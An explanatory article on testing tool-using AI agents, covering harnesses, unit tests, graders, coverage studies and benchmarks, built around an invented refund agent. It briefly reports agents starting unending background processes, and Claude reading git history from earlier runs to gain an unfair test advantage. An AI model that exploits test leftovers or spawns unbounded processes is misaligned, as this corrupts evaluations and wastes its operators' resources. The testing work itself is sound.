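# Testing and reliability evaluation of autonomous AI agents that use many tools

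## What a tool-using agent is and why it is hard to test

An autonomous AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by calling tools in sequence until it determines that the task is complete. A tool is a function that the model can call with arguments, such as a web search, a database lookup or a payment. It returns a result, called an observation, and may also change something in the world. Without tools, a language model can only produce text. Such agents write software, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary programs through their graphical interfaces. Testing an agent means finding out whether it completes its tasks, how often it succeeds when the same task is repeated, and which part is at fault when it fails.

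*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a *harness*. The model has no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. The harness is the software around it that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and manages what the model sees. A test score therefore applies to the model and harness together. The same model in a different harness is a different agent and needs its own tests.

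### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model will read: general instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a tool call or a final message.
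3. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it. The model itself runs nothing. It writes the name of a function and some arguments, and the harness has to make sense of them.
4. The harness adds the call and the observation to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until a stop condition ends it.

The model works only from its context, which keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Bolin points out that an agent could fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a condensed account of the early steps, without any facts that the harness dropped.

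In the simplest case, a run ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a final message. Some harnesses give the model a special "finish" tool instead. Either way the model decides when to stop, so builders add hard limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as the common ones. These limits vary between harnesses. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran one model inside several existing harnesses and kept each harness's own rules. Nanobot stopped after 30 iterations or 300 seconds, Hermes after 50 iterations or 300 seconds, and Agent-Zero after 1,200 seconds. A run that timed out scored zero and was not retried. The same model would therefore fail a task that needs 400 seconds in nanobot and Hermes but could pass it in Agent-Zero.

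The open-source agents of spring 2023 showed how agents can behave under loose limits. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT (at first spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. At about the same time, the investor Yohei Nakajima wrote BabyAGI, which began as an attempt to automate an entire company with GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). AutoGPT's user guide warned that continuous mode, in which nobody approves the individual steps, "may cause your AI to run forever", and it offered an option to cap the number of steps. The agent often repeated itself. One early user reported on the blog Thought Eddies that they had asked it for a simple, healthy recipe. AutoGPT opened a recipe page, its browsing tool reported that the text contained no such recipe, and the agent searched the same site again several times. Using GPT-4, AutoGPT completed 24% of 50 shopping tasks and 48.5%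 of 134 simulated household tasks in tests reported in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023). By 2024, the project described an agent as a workflow that the user designs (Richards, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) still found repetition in later agents, which made the identical call on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's.

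### When several agents share the work

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own loop and context. One agent passes work to another by handing over control or by delegating a subtask and waiting for the answer. The receiving agent has only the information in the message it gets. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports that messages between agents in its tests frequently left out crucial information such as account credentials. The forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* describes a similar problem in AutoGPT. The main agent started a helper to generate story ideas, but the helper's prompt didn't include the results of the previous operation. The developer who wrote the post added an argument to pass those results to the helper.

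Stopping also gets harder, because two agents can each behave sensibly and still keep each other busy without end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents with access to email, chat and files, found that they fell into conversational loops that used up resources. They also readily started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests. A turn limit may not help if the developer sets it outside the path that repeats, which Hou and colleagues list among the ways existing limits fail. A tester has to examine the messages between agents and the limits on the whole exchange, as well as each agent.

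### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop gives an agent five tools for handling refund requests.

| Tool | What it returns | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | Item, price, payment method and delivery date for an order number | Nothing |
| read_policy | The shop's rules on a given subject | Nothing |
| issue_refund | Confirmation that the payment system has accepted the refund | Moves money to the customer |
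| check_payment_status | Whether a refund is pending, complete or failed | Nothing |
| send_email | Confirmation of sending | Puts a message in the customer's inbox |

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model first calls find_order with the number 4417. The harness runs the call and returns the observation: one kettle, $38, paid by card, delivered six days ago. The model then calls read_policy for damaged goods, which returns the shop's rule that it refunds them in full within 30 days of delivery, but a person must approve anything above $100. The order is within both limits, so the model calls issue_refund for $38 on order 4417. The payment system accepts the refund and marks it as pending. The model calls check_payment_status, which returns "complete", and then calls send_email to send the customer a short confirmation. On its sixth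 turn, the model calls no tool and writes a closing message saying that the customer has the refund, and the harness ends the run.

The kettle case is one *task*, which is a test case with a starting state (the order exists and nobody has refunded it), an instruction and criteria for success. One attempt at a task is a *run*, and the complete record of its messages, calls and observations is its *trajectory*. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a trial and a transcript. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends, whatever the agent's closing message says. In the kettle case, a successful run ends with one refund of $38 in the payment system and one email sent. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

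A *grader* decides whether the run succeeded. It can be code, another language model or a person, and a task can have more than one grader. In Anthropic's example of a refund test, code checks that the support ticket is resolved, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the refund was processed and was no more than $100. The test also allows at most ten turns, and a language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy.

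Tests also differ in how much of the system they cover. A *component test* checks one part on its own. For example, a tester might call find_order with a nonexistent order number and check the error, or give the model the kettle case up to the policy text and check whether its next call requests the right refund. An *end-to-end test* gives the whole agent the complete task and grades the result.

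### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A conventional software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. A test that passes today should pass tomorrow unless somebody changes the code. This method still works for the find_order function and most of the harness, which are ordinary programs, but it works badly for the agent as a whole, for four reasons.

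An agent can behave differently each time it is given the same input, because a language model normally picks each fragment of text with some randomness and the surrounding system adds variation of its own. Wiedmann and colleagues set coding agents four scientific tasks, tried 432 configurations on each (varying the information given, the time allowed, the size of the model and so on) and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The share ranged from 18% on multiple-choice astronomy questions to 72% on predicting how RNA molecules fold. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably account for part of this, since slow runs ran out of time. Even so, a tester who ran each configuration only once could not have known which ones were dependable. In the discussion of Auto-GPT release 0.4.3, a user reported that the agent would "sometimes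 get close to succeeding and other times wildly miss the mark", even though each session started with the same plan, a cleared memory and an empty folder. Turning the randomness down helps, but some variation can remain. Yang and colleagues set it close to zero and thought one run of plain AutoGPT was enough, but they still saw small variations when they gave it suggestions from another model, so they averaged two runs for those versions.

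An agent can often complete a task correctly in more than one way. The refund agent could read the policy before looking up the order, or check the payment status twice, and serve the customer just as well. A test that requires the five calls in the order above would fail these runs. Anthropic reports a harder case from τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, and the test marked the run as a failure, though an airline might agree with that grade. Sometimes the instructions omit something the test requires. An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check for it in one particular place. Grading the outcome avoids much of this trouble, but it would also pass a refund agent that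 gets the kettle right without ever opening the policy.

Errors carry forward because each call and observation stays in the context and later steps build on them. If the agent looks up 4471 instead of 4417, every following call can be reasonable given the context, and the money still goes to the wrong person. A small chance of error at each step can therefore become a large one over a long run. *AgentBench* (2023), an early benchmark of 27 models, includes a run in which GPT-3.5 has to find a bar of soap in a simulated room and put it on the countertop. The model looks in cabinet 1, closes it and tries to examine cabinet 2, apparently without having moved there first. The environment returns a message that cabinet 1 is closed, and the model opens cabinet 1 again. It opens that cabinet five times in all and has not seen inside any other by the end of the printed run.

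On the same task, GPT-4 walked to each cabinet in turn. It also made a mistake, declaring that the room held no soap, but when nothing happened it kept looking and found the soap on the countertop. A tester who stopped every run at its first error would have missed that success. Testers therefore have to let the run continue and work out afterwards which errors mattered.

Tools have side effects. After one successful run the kettle refund already exists, so a second run would start from a different state, in which the agent should refuse. The tester therefore has to restore the starting state before every run, and simultaneous runs must not share a database. *AgentBench* handled this by putting its more complex environments in separate containers, which are isolated from one another. Testers also can't run issue_refund a thousand times against a real bank account, so they need a stand-in,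 and the test is only as good as the stand-in's resemblance to the real payment system. Side effects can even disrupt the test itself. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, some of the agents failed because they killed their own process.

Testers usually start with an agent's parts, because a broken find_order is easier to discover by testing it alone than through a hundred failed refunds. Next they test the whole agent on complete tasks, and then they repeat the runs to measure how reliable it is. When runs fail, they read the trajectories to find the cause and repair it, whether it is in a tool, an instruction, the harness or the model. Then they test again, including on tasks the agent used to pass, because a repair can break something else.

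## Testing the parts: tools, harness code and single tool calls

Component tests usually start with the most predictable parts of an agent. Testers check each tool by itself, then run the harness with scripted replies in place of the model's, and finally give the real model single decisions to make.

Tool and harness tests involve no model, so they run quickly and give the same result every time. Pydantic's *Unit testing*, the guide for a Python agent framework, recommends them before release and after every change. It also warns that they don't measure the quality of the model's answers.

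### Testing each tool

A unit test runs one piece of code in isolation and checks the result. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure as arrange, act and assert: the test sets up a starting state, runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. The test replaces outside systems, such as a bank's, with *mocks*, which have the same interface but return replies the tester has chosen.

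For issue_refund, the mock could be a small payment system that keeps its list of refunds in memory. Each test would then check both the observation the agent would read and the refunds recorded in that list.

| Case | What the test does | Expected observation | Refunds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests $38 for order 4417 | Accepted, pending | One, of $38 |
| Empty | Leaves the order number blank | Error naming the order number | None |
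| Malformed | Gives the amount as "thirty-eight" | Error saying the amount must be a number | None |
| Failing | Makes the payment system reject the request | Refund failed, no money moved | None |
| Failing | Drops the connection after the payment system accepts | Result unknown, check the payment status | One, of $38 |
| Repeated | Sends the normal request twice | Order already has a refund | One, of $38 |

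The dropped connection is the easiest case to forget. If the tool reports a plain failure, the agent will probably try again, and the customer may get $76. The test for a repeated request guards against that:

```python
def test_second_refund_moves_no_money():
    # arrange: a mock payment system with one paid order
    payments = MockPayments(paid={"4417": 38.00})

    # act: request the same refund twice
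    first = issue_refund(payments, order="4417", amount=38.00)
    second = issue_refund(payments, order="4417", amount=38.00)

    # assert: the customer got the money once
    assert first.status == "pending"
    assert second.error == "order 4417 already has a refund"
    assert payments.refunds == [("4417", 38.00)]
```

Tools that only read data need the same cases. find_order should return different observations when it finds nothing and when the database is down, because the agent should ask the customer for another number in the first case and wait in the second. A result can also be too large. One bug report collected for *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that retrieved ten thousand database records when the user wanted one. The result exceeded the model's context window and the agent crashed.

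Tests should also cover valid but unusual arguments. In another report, Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, passed a commit message containing backticks to the system shell. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message, though the model had made no mistake.

### Testing the harness with a scripted model

Chen and colleagues read bug reports from four open-source projects and found 255 bugs that appear only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. In 62 of them, the model called a real tool with an argument value that the tool or harness could not handle. In 49, the model's output did not match the format that the harness expected. The model returned nothing in 12 and used a nonexistent tool or argument name in 11. A real model might make such a mistake only once in a thousand calls, so testers script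 the faulty output instead of waiting for a model to produce it.

Agent frameworks supply the parts for this. In Pydantic's framework, a function written by the tester can produce the model's replies, and a separate setting blocks accidental requests to a real model. The workflow platform Temporal offers a fake model that returns scripted replies, including tool calls. A test of a malformed call to issue_refund might look like this:

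```python
def test_refund_call_without_amount():
    payments = MockPayments(paid={"4417": 38.00})
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("issue_refund", order="4417"),   # no amount
        final_message("I could not issue the refund."),
    ])

    run = Harness(model, shop_tools(payments)).run("Refund order 4417")

    assert payments.refunds == []              # no money moved
    assert "amount" in run.observations[0]     # the error names the problem
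    assert model.times_called == 2             # the model got another turn
```

The last two checks require the harness to return an observation that a real model could use to correct its mistake, which many harnesses don't do. For example, in the agent framework CrewAI, a model called a tool for questioning a coworker but left out the coworker's name. The harness substituted an empty value and ran the tool anyway, and the user saw only a raw Python error about a "NoneType" object.

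The same kind of mistake has different effects in different harnesses. Among the bugs with unexpected arguments, 11 of 12 in the LangChain framework caused a crash. In Gemini-CLI, which often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, 13 of 29 led to retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 put an error message in the output. The fixes developers accepted commonly check the arguments before the tool runs. For example, Gemini-CLI now rejects file-read requests with an undefined path.

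The tester can write similar scripts for an unknown tool name, an empty reply and plain text in place of an expected tool call. A script that repeats one bad call forever shows whether the turn limit works. Analysis of the source code can also find loops that have no limit. Slow tools need a test as well. In one Codex bug, the harness stopped a command that had timed out, but a process started by that command kept running and held its output channel open, so the harness kept waiting for the output to end.

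In the largest group, 108 of the 255 bugs in the collection, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result without any warning. A test that only looks for crashes would miss these bugs. One user's agent described checking a web page in the browser's developer tools, but the harness had no record of the call. Harness tests therefore need to examine the record of tool calls and the final state, as the refund test does with its list of payments.

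### Testing a single decision

Once the tools and harness work, the tester can put the real model back and test one decision at a time. The tester gives the model a fixed context that ends at a chosen point in the run, then grades the model's next reply without continuing the run. In the kettle case, the right reply after the policy text is a call to issue_refund for $38.

Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, break the decision into several questions, which have their own metrics:

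- Should the model call a tool at all? *Invocation accuracy* is the share of cases in which it decides this correctly.
- Which tool should it call? *Tool selection accuracy* is the share in which it picks the right one.
- Which arguments does the tool need? The *parameter name F1 score* combines precision (the share of the supplied names that are right) with recall (the share of the required names that the model supplied). If issue_refund needs an order and an amount, and the model supplies both plus an invented "currency", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.
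- Are the values right?

The test set needs cases where the right decision is to do nothing. The refund agent should call no tool when a customer writes "thank you", and it shouldn't call issue_refund for a $140 item that nobody has approved. Without such cases, a model that issues a refund every time would get a perfect score.

A program can grade most of these replies. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool calls, converts the model's call into a syntax tree, which represents the call's structure, and compares it with a reference (*Notation Matters*, 2026). Differences in spacing therefore don't count as errors. The method needs no second model as a judge and always gives the same grade to the same reply. The benchmark includes requests that none of the available tools can handle, as well as cases with several calls or a missing tool.

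Some syntax-tree checks establish only that a call is well formed. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that these checks can miss wrong or invented values. For example, a call that refunds $83 instead of $38 would pass. Comparing the call with a reference that specifies the amount would catch this error, but references are harder to write for arguments with many acceptable values, such as a free-text reason for the refund. The alternative is to run the call against a mock and check the result.

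Unlike the earlier tests, these need several repetitions. A model that chooses the wrong tool in one of twenty attempts will pass a test that is run only once 95% of the time.

### Structural testing with recorded trajectories

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines these techniques, which engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use on their own agents. *Structural testing* means checking what happens inside the agent as well as its final answer. The harness saves the trajectory, including each use of memory, as a list of timed entries called a trace. The test then checks that the trace contains the right calls.

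One of their agents helps drivers with their cars. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update the account. The test passes if the trace contains a lookup of the customer and an update with the right customer number and phone number. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's reply, so the engineers can test the agent in another language by translating only the customer's message.

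Mocked and real replies can also alternate within one conversation. In another test, the customer eventually asks for an appointment to fit winter tires. A script supplies the agent's greeting, its diagnosis of the car and its report that everything is fine. The real model then takes over, and the test checks whether it looks up the available appointments and books the right one with the right reason. Without the script, the engineers would have to repeat the conversation until the model happened to reach the point they wanted to test.

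A trace also shows the order of the calls. One agent investigates failures in cloud systems, and its engineers require it to read the system's architecture before the error logs, because many services produce similar errors and the logs alone can suggest a false cause. But a test that required the refund agent to make its calls in one fixed order would fail some good runs.

The engineers run many lightweight component tests first, then tests of how the components interact, and only a few tests of the whole agent. If one layer fails, they don't run the next, which takes more resources. They also warn against mocking every part, because such a test can't show how the real parts work together.

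The evidence for the method is thin so far. Kohl and colleagues report that developers found the causes of failures faster and wrote reusable tests, but they did not compare teams with and without the method. Their tests covered 96% of the driver agent's code, but the measured code had only 136 statements, while large agents have hundreds of thousands of lines.

### How much of the harness do existing tests check?

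Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. They ran the projects' own tests and calculated three measures:

- *Line coverage* is the number of lines that at least one test runs, divided by all executable lines.
- *Branch coverage* is the number of decision outcomes that at least one test reaches, divided by all possible outcomes. A simple "if" has two outcomes.
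- *Mutation score* shows whether the tests notice faults. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate error, called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered copy. The score is the number of killed mutants divided by all mutants.

Code can have full coverage and still have poor tests. Suppose the refund agent's harness requires a person's approval for refunds above $100. Tests with refunds of $38 and $150 reach both outcomes, so branch coverage is 100%. If a mutant changes "above $100" to "$100 or more", both tests still pass, so the mutant survives. Only a test with a refund of exactly $100 would kill it.

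The researchers concentrated on harness code that depends on what the model produces. In their notation, H(A) is the set of all harness statements in agent A, and S is the set of statements that call the model. The model-dependent code is

LDH(A) = { h in H(A) : h depends on some s in S },

where the dependence can be direct or pass through other statements. A statement depends on the model if it uses a value that comes from the model's reply, or if the reply determines whether the statement runs at all. In the refund agent, the code that reads the amount, compares it with $100 and sends the request to the payment system is model-dependent. The code that loads the shop's passwords at startup is not.

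The researchers built an analysis program that finds such code automatically. It marks each model call as a source, follows the reply through assignments, data fields and function calls, and marks everything the reply affects, repeating this until it finds nothing new. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches, so it has more than its share of the decisions.

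| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 44% | 41% | 34% |

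These figures from Xiong and colleagues apply only to the model-dependent code. Across whole projects, tests covered an average of 49% of lines and 37% of branches. About two-thirds of the deliberate errors in the model-dependent code went unnoticed. For 38% of the errors, no test ran the affected code, and for another 26%, a test ran it but still passed.

The number of tests doesn't explain the spread. Kimi Code and Roo Code are coding agents of similar size, with 595 and 549 tests, yet their line coverage differs by 25 points. The researchers compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and concluded that the hard part of testing is setting up realistic situations. A model's reply passes through several components before it reaches the deeper code, and each component requires certain fields, earlier events and stored data. The researchers call these requirements contracts.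 For example, a test of how the refund agent handles a failed payment needs an earlier refund call and a payment status that refers to that call. If the two don't match, the harness may reject the status before it reaches the code being tested.

Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build valid replies, reproduce whole sequences of calls and simulate the model provider's server. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but its developers write them case by case. We can't establish from two projects alone that the helpers caused the difference between the projects.

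The results for 700 decision points across the ten projects fit the explanation, though. Tests reached every outcome at 26% of them, only some outcomes at 25% and none at 50%. Code that handles tool calls, whose arguments have an explicit format, was tested best, with every outcome reached at 38% of its decision points. That share was only 18% for code that recovers from errors and 14% for code that coordinates the agent's work, where a test first has to recreate a history of earlier steps.

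### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code. Like general test generators, it finds code that the existing tests don't reach, prompts the model to write a test, and repeats this for whatever is still untested. It adds instructions to follow the contracts between components, and a tool the model can use to look up the definition of any class or function. For example, if a test needs a valid "Action" object, the model can look up which fields it must have.

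With two hours per project and GPT-5-mini as the model, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by about 26 percentage points on average and branch coverage by about 25. A version without the instructions and lookup tool achieved about half those gains.

Coverage alone doesn't show that tests find real faults, so the researchers also collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the projects' tests had missed. They gave each generator the location of the faulty code, but neither the fix nor a description of the bug. A bug counted as detected if the new test failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and a manual check confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 of the 250 bugs, and 15 without contract support. The best existing generators, CoverUp for Python projects and Qodo Cover for TypeScript projects, found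 2 in total.

HarnessTester cost $1.80 per bug found, compared with $10.84 for the existing generators, and produced seven false alarms. It missed 83% of the bugs, even with information about where to look. If HarnessTester finds no bugs in a harness, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

The researchers chose 100 functions per codebase from recent versions of the agents and found 122 bugs, 34 already known and 88 new. They could not report the 11 new bugs in Roo Code because its repository had closed to new reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, and 64 had a fix or a proposed fix by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

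One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. It saves a history of its actions, in which it is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with a label. The code did this for plain text and simple lists but skipped lists inside other lists. HarnessTester's test put a made-up access token in a table of input data, built a valid history around it, saved the history and found the token in the file. The developers corrected the code to search every level of nested lists.

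### What agent projects test in practice

The ten agents are large and popular. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked at a broader group of 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. They recorded which kinds of test each project contained, and a project could count in several categories.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
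|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 50% |
| Tests with malicious instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5% |

Conventional tests check, for example, whether the agent reads a tool's arguments correctly or saves its settings. Security tests check that an action stays within its limits. Browser Use, for instance, tests that the agent can't open forbidden websites, even by adding login details to the address. Evaluations check the model's choices, such as whether Gemini-CLI selects the expected sequence of tools. The rarest tests check whether text from a web page or file can make the agent depart from the user's request.

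These counts show only that a test exists. A project with RD-Agent's 5% coverage would count the same as one with Kimi Code's 93%. Companies may also have private tests that the researchers couldn't see.

Hasan and colleagues sampled tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications to study how developers divide their testing effort. More than 70% of the effort went to tools, workflows and other predictable parts, and less than 5% went to the part in which the model plans. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Testing tools thoroughly is sensible, but a developer who rewords the refund agent's instructions can change its decisions without touching any code. The tools' unit tests would still pass, so the developer also needs tests of single decisions to notice the change.

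Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails when somebody removes the required safeguard. For the refund agent, a developer can delete the $100 approval check and run the tests to see whether any fail. The developer should repeat this for every other route to a refund, because a check on one route may not protect another.

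## Testing the whole system on complete tasks

To test the refund agent end to end, the tester needs a mock shop, a customer with a request, and a grader that distinguishes good runs from bad ones. A fault in any of these will usually look like a failure of the agent.

### Building a task

Restoring the database before each run may not be enough to give every run the same start. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier runs. Runs that share a machine can also fail together if it runs out of memory, and a tester who counts these as separate failures blames the agent several times for one fault in the test.

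Some tools are hard to reset because they belong to a person's account. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of applications such as Slack and Instagram. They wrote valid calls by hand and ran them on the real services with test accounts. A language model then produced faulty calls, such as ones with missing fields or contradictory arguments, and the researchers recorded the real error messages. A model used these records to write a Python program for each tool. The programs keep track of changes, so a calendar event that the agent creates is still there on the next call. But they may behave wrongly in situations that the recorded calls didn't cover.

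The next step is to write the instruction. Under Anthropic's rule, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. "Sort out my broken kettle" breaks this rule, because one expert might accept a replacement while another expects a refund. In the kettle task, the customer asks for a refund, and the agent's general instructions require it to read the policy before moving money and to confirm the result by email.

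The tester then writes a reference solution, a run known to be correct. For the kettle, this can be a short script that makes the right five calls. If the graders reject it, either the task or a grader is broken. The graders should also reject a run in which the agent does nothing. Faults can remain after both checks. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

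Like a test of single decisions, a set of complete tasks needs cases where the agent should hold back. Anthropic learned this when it tested web search in Claude. It included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A balanced set for the refund agent might begin like this:

| Customer's situation | Correct outcome |
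|---|---|
| Cracked $38 kettle, delivered six days ago | One refund of $38, one email |
| Broken $140 coffee machine, delivered six days ago | No refund, email says that a person must approve it |
| Cracked kettle, delivered 45 days ago | No refund, email explains the 30-day limit |
| Cracked kettle, refunded yesterday | No second refund, email mentions the first |
| Order number belongs to another customer | No refund, email reveals nothing about the order |

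Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are a good start. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set of tasks can detect.

### Grading the outcome, the answer or the trajectory

A grader can examine the shop's state after the run, what the agent told the customer, or the calls the agent made. The table shows how a simple version of each check would grade four invented runs of the kettle task. The trajectory check requires exactly the five calls in the reference solution.

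| Run | Outcome | Answer | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a refund but never issues it | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds $38 without reading the policy | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds $38 but tells the customer it was $83 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Refunds $38 and checks the payment twice | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the last run is good, and each check judges two of the four runs correctly. Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, but a few rules about the path are still worth checking separately, such as whether the agent reads the policy before it pays out money.

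For research tasks, the answer may be the only thing to grade. Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the sources support the claims, whether the key facts are present and whether the sources are good. It also recommends partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but the tester should report the pass rate separately because neither agent completed the refund.

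### Code, models and people as graders

Grading with code is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time. Code can easily check a payment record, but it can't determine whether an email is clear, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

A language model can grade the email, but it costs more and may give a different grade when run again. Anthropic recommends comparing its grades with those of human experts, having it grade one quality at a time, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

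Human judgments are the standard for checking other graders, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed the results of an automatic grader. Their agreement on whether a task's reference answer was correct was 0.65 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Graders for the kettle refund

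Code can grade most of the kettle task. The function below compares the shop's state before and after the run, then checks the one rule about the agent's path.

```python
def grade_kettle_run(before, after, trajectory):
    # outcome: one new refund, for the right order and amount
    refund_ok = after.refunds == before.refunds + [("4417", 38.00)]

    # outcome: one new email, to the customer who placed the order
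    new_emails = after.emails[len(before.emails):]
    customer = before.orders["4417"].email
    email_ok = [e.to for e in new_emails] == [customer]

    if not (refund_ok and email_ok):
        return False

    # trajectory: the agent read the policy before it moved money
    tools = [call.tool for call in trajectory.calls]
    return "read_policy" in tools[:tools.index("issue_refund")]
```

The first check compares the whole list of refunds, so the run also fails if the agent pays twice or pays somebody else. The function allows extra lookups and status checks, in any order.

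A language model grades the text of the email. It receives the email and the trajectory, and answers each question in a separate call with "yes", "no" or "unknown":

1. Does the email give the refund as $38?
2. Does its description of the payment match the last status the agent received?
3. Does it promise anything that the agent did not do, such as sending a new kettle?

The run passes if the function returns True and the answers are yes, yes and no. If any answer is "unknown", a person reads the email. That person also reads a sample of the other emails. Before using these graders on an agent, the tester tries them on the reference solution and on the four runs in the table above. The first three runs should fail, and the fourth should pass.

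### Three designs for tests with many tools

τ-bench tests customer service agents in a simulated conversation. A language model plays a customer, for example one who wants to change a flight, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants while using tools that read and change a database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, so the order of the calls doesn't matter. Since the customer is also a model, a run can fail because the customer forgot a detail. The airline and shop tools are invented, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may differ substantially from real systems.

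An agent can leave the database correct and still break a rule, for example by changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to check complete τ-bench trajectories for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, missing identity checks, giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy, and wrong charges or refunds, which were the most common.

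*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with real tools and grades the final answer. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Programs called MCP servers each offer a group of tools, such as those for a calendar or a database. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks for 36 real servers with 220 tools in total. Each task is a single request that doesn't name the tools and typically needs three to six calls. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 distractors that look plausible but aren't needed. In about a third of the tasks, the result of one call determines which tool the agent should use next.

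Every task has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. A judge model gives 1 point for each correct fact, half a point for a partial one and nothing for a missing or wrong one. The average is the coverage score, and the pass mark is 0.75. An answer with three correct facts and two partial ones scores (3 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8 and passes. An answer with four correct facts and one false one also scores 0.8, which would be too generous if the false fact were the amount of a refund. The ranking of the models stayed stable when the researchers moved the pass mark to 0.65 or 0.85. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed with the majority verdict of three people 78% of the time.

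Another benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks involving 32 servers and 604 tools, with a separate program to check each task. It therefore needs no judge model, but Bandi and colleagues point out that such benchmarks stay small because writing the tasks and their checkers by hand takes so much work.

Scale AI released half of the 1,000 tasks in its MCP-Atlas benchmark and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. At the time of the release, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%, and GPT-4o scored 7.2%. Scores have risen since then. In June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026), which collects the laboratories' published results, listed 83.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

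We can't tell from that 0.3-point difference which of the two leading models is better, because each company used its own harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% in Anthropic's evaluation but about 77.8% in one by the Chinese company Z.AI, a much larger difference of about 4.4 points.

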